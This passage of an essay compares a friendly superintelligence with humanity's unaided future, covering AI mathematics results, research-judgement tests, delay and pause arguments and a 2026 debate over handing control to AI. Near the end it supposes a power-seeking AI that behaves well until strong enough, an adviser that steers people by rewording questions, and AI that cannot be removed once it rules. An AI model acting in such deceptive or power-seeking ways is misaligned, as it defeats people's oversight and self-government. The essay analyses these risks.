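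People could even run an AI by hand, because a computer program is a list of simple steps. Suppose a model needs a trillion arithmetic operations for each word. Ten billion people each doing one operation every ten seconds would produce a word about every 17 minutes, ignoring mistakes and the time spent passing results around. In this sense, a large enough civilisation could do any calculation. But someone would have to discover the program first, none of the people taking part would understand the answer, and the simulator in Soares's thought experiment would presumably stop them for building a superintelligence.

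### What AI did in mathematics

Until recently, nobody could compare human progress on hard intellectual problems with progress by something better at solving them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's internal Claude models.

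This is overwhelming evidence of speed. At the old pace, resolving 32 of these problems would have taken more than 34 years, and perhaps much longer if the remaining ones were harder. Soares's humans could have waited, though, even if it had taken ten thousand years. The Riemann hypothesis had been unresolved for 167 years, but Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 before Andrew Wiles proved it without AI.

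The largest batch of results came in October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly finding exceptions that a patient search might have turned up.

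Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. If these were all ordinary English, a person could read them in about 50 to 1,000 hours. Following reasoning is far easier than coming up with it, but these estimates don't suggest that the reasoning was too long for any human to follow. OpenAI published prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning.

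Some of the ideas also came from humans. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat close up) with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. The model used both papers in its solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative.

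People invented the trick, so they might eventually have found these uses for it. But someone would have had to know the trick while working on the right problem, and a mathematician can learn only a small part of mathematics. Mathematicians also lose track of what they have already solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Better search tools could fix much of this without superintelligence.

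Another contributor, Tim Santens, had considered one of the October results, known as Quasi-Riemann, complete science fiction. His view is closer to the evidence Soares needs, but it reflects how far away the result seemed to a mathematician in 2026, and mathematicians have been wrong about such things before.

### Telling "faster" from "otherwise impossible"

It would help to know whether people can understand what AI discovers. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. If mathematicians can learn these ideas, explain them to students and extend them without further help, the ideas are within the range of human thought. A good candidate for something beyond us would be a computer-checked proof of readable length that generations of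 specialists still couldn't explain, even with an AI as their teacher.

This test is too generous to humans in one respect, because people can often understand an idea they would never have had. A stricter test would keep some AI solutions secret and let groups of people work on the same problems. If larger groups and longer efforts kept solving more of them, humans would be short of time and people. If success levelled off well below what AI had achieved, however many people and years were added, the individual mind would more likely be the obstacle.

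Researchers could run a quicker version of that experiment on AI instead of waiting thousands of years. They could have many copies of an older model work for a very long time, taking notes and checking one another, and see whether they ever solved everything that a newer model solves in an afternoon. If the copies did, more time could make up for lower-quality thinking, at least over that range of ability. If they stopped improving, Bensinger's view would look more plausible, though a model that judges its own notes poorly might get stuck where people wouldn't.

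None of these tests would measure value. Soares's argument requires that humans would miss things that matter enormously, but a theorem beyond human reach might matter very little. New discoveries are also easier to count than to value. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions of new mathematics papers had doubled in some areas within a year, but that the value of the extra work was hard to judge.

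### Questions whose answers are hard to check

Mathematicians can check a proof, but a civilisation deciding what to do with the universe would face many questions whose answers nobody can check. AI has so far done much worse on those questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

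The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model, and it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But a much larger comparison, *IdeaTaste* (2026), had a similar result. AI agents read the literature in each research area up to the end of 2025 and wrote a total of more than 90,000 proposals for what to do next. The researchers compared these with the papers that people published in the same areas in 2026.

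The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions that people went on to pursue, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Comparing the agents' proposals with what people did could undervalue better ideas, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI. They gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Those ideas seem to have been weak rather than missed opportunities, although a reviewer might also mark down a good idea for being too strange.

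Current models also fall short on more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

A superintelligence would by definition beat the best humans at all these tasks, so the failures of current AI systems can't show that it would have poor judgement. But those failures show that a system can be superhuman at proofs and mediocre at choosing what to work on. AI's record in mathematics therefore tells us little about how much AI would help with moral and political questions.

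People find such judgements difficult too. The researchers in the TASTE study agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions, and 68% of the time afterwards on the preferences they felt strongly about. This is a small sign that talking helps people agree, a hope that is much more ambitious in one proposal for humanity's future.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill both suggest that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a very long time working out what to do with the universe, a period they call the long reflection. A thousand years of debate would put about one five-millionth of the reachable universe out of reach, which is a tiny loss if it avoids a serious mistake about how to use the rest. Of the proposals, the long reflection best fits Soares's unassisted humans because it requires no change to human minds.

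Forethought has developed a similar idea, viatopia, for the period after superintelligence arrives. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* suggests, among other things, keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values and arranging debates so that better arguments win over time. People could try all of this without superintelligence, but they would also have to make sure that whoever enforced the waiting didn't keep power permanently.

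A long reflection would give many people a long time to think, but they would all still have human minds. This may be enough if moral questions can be broken into steps that people can check. If they can't, errors could accumulate as they did for Shanks, with no computer to find them later. For example, if each step of an argument has an independent 99% chance of being right, a hundred steps have only a 37% chance of all being right. People could improve those odds by approaching the same question in several ways and checking whether the answers match, but they would still miss errors caused by blind spots they share.

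A friendly superintelligence would probably make far fewer mistakes, but people who couldn't check its moral arguments would have to trust that they had given it the right goals at the start.

Other proposals for good futures without a friendly superintelligence rely on changing people. In one, individuals gradually extend their abilities in a society where nobody gains a monopoly on power. In the stable world government mentioned earlier, uploaded humans slowly become smarter. These routes might achieve everything a superintelligence could, and their supporters may reasonably prefer them to building an alien mind. They count against the need for AI, but leave open whether people with minds like ours could ever achieve as much.

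### Would superintelligence solve the problems that matter?

The human future could also compare well with the friendly one if superintelligence achieves less than Soares expects. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, objects that people use "intelligence" to mean both the cognitive ability that IQ tests measure and the ability to achieve any kind of goal. More ability to achieve goals solves more problems by definition, but the claim that more cognitive ability does so needs evidence. A brilliant physicist, for example, may be no better than anyone else at ending a feud.

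The objection applies to Soares's picture of intelligence as a general problem-solver. He can reply that a superintelligence, by definition, exceeds people at every cognitive task, including persuasion and negotiation. That is fair, but we still need evidence about how far the best possible persuasion would get with people who don't want to be persuaded.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that most of humanity's big problems are of this kind. It treats intelligence as having many dimensions, with bats and chimpanzees each good at what their own lives require, and it attributes the persistence of climate change and poverty largely to their being collective-action problems. A solution has to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and there may be no such solution. The paper's argument that superintelligence may not arrive soon enough to help with climate change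 matters much less here, because Soares assumes that superintelligence exists and compares futures lasting millions of years.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding questions how much depends on any single mind. He points out that people have always used their latest tools to build the next ones, and that even the most capable technology companies depend entirely on the rest of the world economy. If programmers are only one of many bottlenecks, replacing them with something much better won't transform everything at once. If a project spends a fifth of its time on thinking and the rest on experiments, construction and getting permission, even instantaneous thinking would make it only 1.25 times as fast. If thinking takes nine-tenths of the time, the project could go ten times as fast.

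A superintelligence might also find ways to avoid many of the experiments, so these figures may understate its effect. But they concern speed, which matters little over a million years. The difficulty of reaching agreement could last much longer. Soares thinks an aligned AI might well hand many decisions back to humans. If they then refused to cooperate, it would have to overrule them or let them waste some of its best ideas.

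## Deciding what the comparison justifies

Soares claims that a friendly superintelligence would do a hundred times better than unassisted humans, but he concludes only that humanity shouldn't give up superintelligence for good. Even if his claim is right, it doesn't by itself justify building a superintelligence soon or letting it make the big decisions. People who want to build it soon because more people will die if we wait need to estimate how much hurrying would lower the chance of success. People who want it to make the big decisions because they think it would decide better than humans need a way to tell that a superintelligence is friendly, and a reason to think people lose nothing important when they stop governing themselves.

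### Giving it up for good

If a takeover by misaligned AI is worth nothing, like extinction on the scale used earlier, then building superintelligence is better than never building it when the chance of success is higher than the value of the human future as a fraction of the friendly AI future. That threshold is 1% if the friendly future is a hundred times as good as the human one. Using Soares's odds, and counting glorious human civilisations at half of what is possible, the threshold is about 10%, or 48% if no aliens are coming.

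Such low thresholds apply only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, so they don't by themselves justify building it now. If the chance of success is 20% today and would be 60% after fifty years of research, going ahead today gives up two-thirds of the expected value of waiting.

Even Soares's modest conclusion depends on people eventually getting the chance of success above the threshold. If alignment were impossible, unassisted humans would be the best option, however far they fell short. Someone with an easygoing moral view could also give up superintelligence without much regret. Anyone unsure about this can leave the question open, which is all Soares asks. Leaving it open has little downside unless it leads somebody to build superintelligence too early, and a permanent taboo might be easier to defend than a rule everyone expects to end.

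### What waiting costs the future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care about safety rather than speed in settling space. Stars are burning energy that could support happy lives, and he estimates that we lose more than ten trillion potential lives for each second we delay settling our local supercluster of galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few thousand years wastes a tiny share of what they could support. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, would waste nearly all of it. He reckons that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

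Ord's estimate that we lose one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year gives a similar result. Over a 500-year delay, we would lose one ten-millionth of it. If the delay raised the chance of a friendly superintelligence from 50% to 51%, the gain would be about 200,000 times the loss.

But a civilisation can also destroy itself while it waits. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7% over the next century from everything except misaligned AI. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that such risks stay constant until a friendly superintelligence ends them, and that a disaster leaves nothing of value. The galaxies lost by waiting are too few to affect those figures.

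| Option | Other risks per century | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance that the AI is friendly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | – | 100% | 50% | 0.500 |
| Wait 500 years | 0% | 100% | 51% | 0.510 |
| Wait 500 years | 0.4% | 98% | 51% | 0.500 |
| Wait 500 years | 7% | 70% | 51% | 0.355 |
| Wait 10 years | 7% | 99.3% | 51% | 0.506 |

So a 500-year delay that raises the chance of success by one percentage point is well worth it if the world is otherwise nearly safe, but a terrible mistake if the risk stays at 7% per century. In that case, the delay would have to raise the chance of success from 50% to about 72% to be worthwhile. Five centuries of research might well do that, since people have worked on alignment for only a few decades.

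None of this contradicts Bostrom, because a delay that exposes people to other dangers may not reduce the total risk. He also gave such dangers as one reason for favouring speed in his other 2003 paper.

### What waiting costs people alive now

Nearly all the value in those calculations belongs to people who don't exist yet. But about 60 million people die every year, and a friendly superintelligence might be able to save most of them by curing disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers the question from a person-affecting stance, counting only what happens to people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. This differs from Russian roulette, where players would be safe if they stopped.

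In his simplest model, launching superintelligence would give people longer lives on average than never launching it, even with a risk of disaster of up to 97%. For example, someone who has 40 years left might expect 1,400 more if superintelligence went well. With a 3% chance of success, launching gives that person an average of 42 years.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models allow for progress in safety research, differences in the quality of life and the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its remaining length, for instance, the break-even risk in the example would drop from 97% to 83%. He still finds that high risks are often worth accepting, and that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for hurrying. For many of the settings he tries, the best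 plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, presumably because researchers can learn most about a system's safety once they can study it directly.

By a rough calculation, this view would justify a one-year delay if it raised the chance of success from 50% to at least 50.4%, because about 0.75% of the people now alive die each year. A ten-year delay would have to raise it to about 54%. A 500-year delay could hardly ever be worthwhile, because nobody alive today would live to see it end.

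In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom emphasises that the paper leaves out the impersonal perspective, which is mainly about existential risk, and so doesn't settle which timing would be best overall. He also accepts that people want things life expectancy doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. The statistician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

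An average can also hide a conflict between generations. A healthy 20-year-old would almost certainly survive a ten-year delay, but most 90-year-olds wouldn't. A policy that lengthens the average life may therefore require the young to risk nearly everything for the sake of the old.

### Calls to wait

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Yudkowsky call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They think rushing to build superintelligence would kill everyone, including the sick people it is supposed to help. They would rather speed up medical research, with help from narrow AI, and preserve the brains of dying people until doctors can revive them. As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

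Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so that part of Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is a gamble too. Much of the rest of their disagreement with Bostrom is about probabilities. Even if ordinary medicine doubled the 40 years in the earlier example, the break-even risk would drop only from 97% to 94%. To reject the gamble on superintelligence on behalf of people alive now, they have to believe either that disaster is nearly certain or that waiting would improve the odds quickly enough.

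In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama.

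A person can accept everything Soares says about friendly superintelligence and still sign this statement, because the prohibition is meant to end. But scientists might never reach a consensus, or the officials enforcing the ban might not want to lift it. If a ban raised the chance of success from 50% to 51% but had a 2% chance of becoming permanent, the gain would disappear for someone who thought a future without superintelligence was worth almost nothing by comparison. The more strongly a person believes Soares's claim, the more they should care about how a ban would end.

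By November 2026, people who agreed on waiting were arguing about who should stop first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigning mainly for companies to stop on their own and raise awareness. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

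In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version of the unilateral pause that would set a company back less. The company would stop its work on more capable AI, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals didn't follow. Like the settlers deciding whether to arm, a company that held back alone would fall behind, but only for a while. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

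All these plans leave the decision to companies or governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of both. This would partly answer the complaint that nobody has asked the people at risk, though governments would still have to enforce the assembly's decisions.

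### The 2026 dispute over handing over control

Even people who agree about when to build superintelligence can disagree about how much authority to give it. This became a public quarrel in November 2026. The month before, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had given a lecture at Harvard, which he adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes more and more control of companies and governing bodies. He said people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

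Ball despises the consensus and thinks its supporters have overestimated how fast AI will displace people. If someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair criticism of their forecasts, but weak evidence about systems that exceed people at practically everything. Ball concedes that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, we might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism.

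A week after the essay appeared, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached their own consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so we can't tell how many employees think this. It also cites remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

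Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a ruler's efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many such tasks and would save a lot of lives, but that he would consider limits on letting AI build more powerful AI. Axios stood by its report.

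The heads of rival AI projects had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also called handing over governance a "terrible idea". Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism.

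Every executive in the dispute opposes AI government, at least in public. But in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with everything else he has said publicly. Mowshowitz is more worried that the companies know a handover would be deeply unpopular but have no better plan.

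### Is it irrational to refuse a better decision-maker?

Supporters of a handover often start with driving. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If AI drivers caused a tenth as many deaths, a country that insisted on human drivers would be accepting 36,000 avoidable deaths a year. Supporters reason the same way about curing diseases and preventing disasters. If you know that a superintelligence would decide better than you by your own standards, deciding for yourself means knowingly choosing a worse result, which seems irrational and may be wrong if other people suffer for it.

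This is a strong argument about driving, because nearly everyone agrees on what a good journey is and statisticians can count crashes. A government's mistakes are harder to count, because people disagree about what governments are for and no country can run its history a thousand times to see which ruler does best. So for most political questions, it isn't clear what evidence could show that an AI was "demonstrably" better.

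Amodei's distinction between tasks and government fits this difference, but the line between them is hard to draw. An AI that drives a car is doing a task, while one that sets the speed limits, routes the traffic and decides which neighbourhoods get new roads is governing. A city could move from the first to the second by small steps that each save lives. Whether people can still change the AI's goals and take the job back may matter more than where the line falls.

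Another objection is that running our own affairs may be part of what makes a future good. Most adults wouldn't want a wise guardian to choose their career and spouse, even if the guardian chose better. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects to a future in which people live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

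Supporters of a handover can reply that most people value self-government only up to a point. People already leave many decisions to judges, doctors and central banks, and parents whose child was dying of a curable disease might not care who had approved the cure. A weaker reply is that groups have lost power before without their lives getting worse. Aristocrats lost much of their power during the Industrial Revolution, and few people think that was a disaster, but they kept a share in governing. Under a full handover, no human would have a share.

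Valuing self-government is a reason to limit a superintelligence's authority, but not necessarily a reason to avoid building one. Suppose AI rule would produce a future worth 100, not counting any value in self-government, and humans with a superintelligence as their adviser would achieve 90. Anyone who values self-government at more than 10 should prefer the adviser to AI rule. If humans without superintelligence would achieve only 1, self-government is no reason to forgo the adviser, since people would govern themselves either way.

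A friendly superintelligence would, by definition, let people govern themselves if they would ideally want that. If they would ideally want it to rule, it could do so with their idealised approval, but this objection would still apply because idealised approval isn't consent. A surgeon has to ask a patient before operating, even when sure that the patient would agree if they understood the operation.

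Nobody yet knows how to check that a superintelligence is friendly. Teslo quotes Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that they ever could be. A good record wouldn't be enough, because a system with a 0.3% chance of causing a disaster each time it made a major decision would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without one. If it then ruled for millions of years, a disaster would be almost certain. An AI seeking power for its own ends would also have a strong reason to behave well until it had enough. People may never be able to remove the wrong AI once it rules them, though they can survive trusting the wrong one as an adviser if they find out in time.

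### Advice and guardrails

Much of what makes a friendly superintelligence valuable doesn't require it to rule. It could design a vaccine and let doctors decide whether to use it, or point out an error in a moral argument and let people think again. It could also protect people without running their lives. If we use Soares's odds and count glorious human civilisations as worth half of what is possible, an AI that only kept aliens out would close about 42% of the gap between the human future and the friendly one. If those civilisations are worth only a hundredth of what is possible, it would close about 12%, and closing the rest would take a great deal of good advice.

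People might ignore a superintelligence's advice or use it for terrible ends, as could happen if it served a single ruler. Some decisions, such as how to stop an attack by another AI, also have to be made too fast to consult a human. But the greatest difficulty may be that an adviser can end up ruling. Rewording a question can change even philosophers' choices, so a superintelligence could get the answer it wanted without lying.

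Competition could have the same effect. If companies that do whatever their AI suggests grow faster than companies that stop to think, the cautious ones will go out of business or copy them. The same could happen to armies and governments. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might still sign every decision, but mostly as a formality.

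Soares finds plausible an arrangement in which a superintelligence keeps some guardrails but hands many choices back, so he doesn't assume it would rule. People would have a lot of say over the future, and so would the stranger minds they might build or become. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five versions of a handover. Soares's suggestion sounds closest to "Night Watchman", named after the political theory that the state should only protect people from violence, theft and fraud. In the version called "God", the AI arranges the world as it sees fit.

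Guardrails would still transfer a lot of power to the AI. An AI that can stop anyone from building a dangerous weapon or founding a permanent tyranny has to be stronger than every government, and somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous. If people can change the guardrails, a majority might remove the ones that protect a minority, but if they can't, they have permanently given up the most important decisions, even if they make all the others. One compromise could be rules that change only after a large majority has voted for the change several times over a century, though the superintelligence enforcing them would still have to be willing to obey the vote.

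The computer scientist Boaz Barak believes people can keep control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. As Mowshowitz points out, this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to impose one. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, every proposed alternative to a handover is either worse or too unstable to last. If that is right, people can't rely on having the benefits of superintelligence while still governing themselves. Someone who cares enough about self-government could then accept Soares's comparison and still prefer to give up superintelligence permanently.
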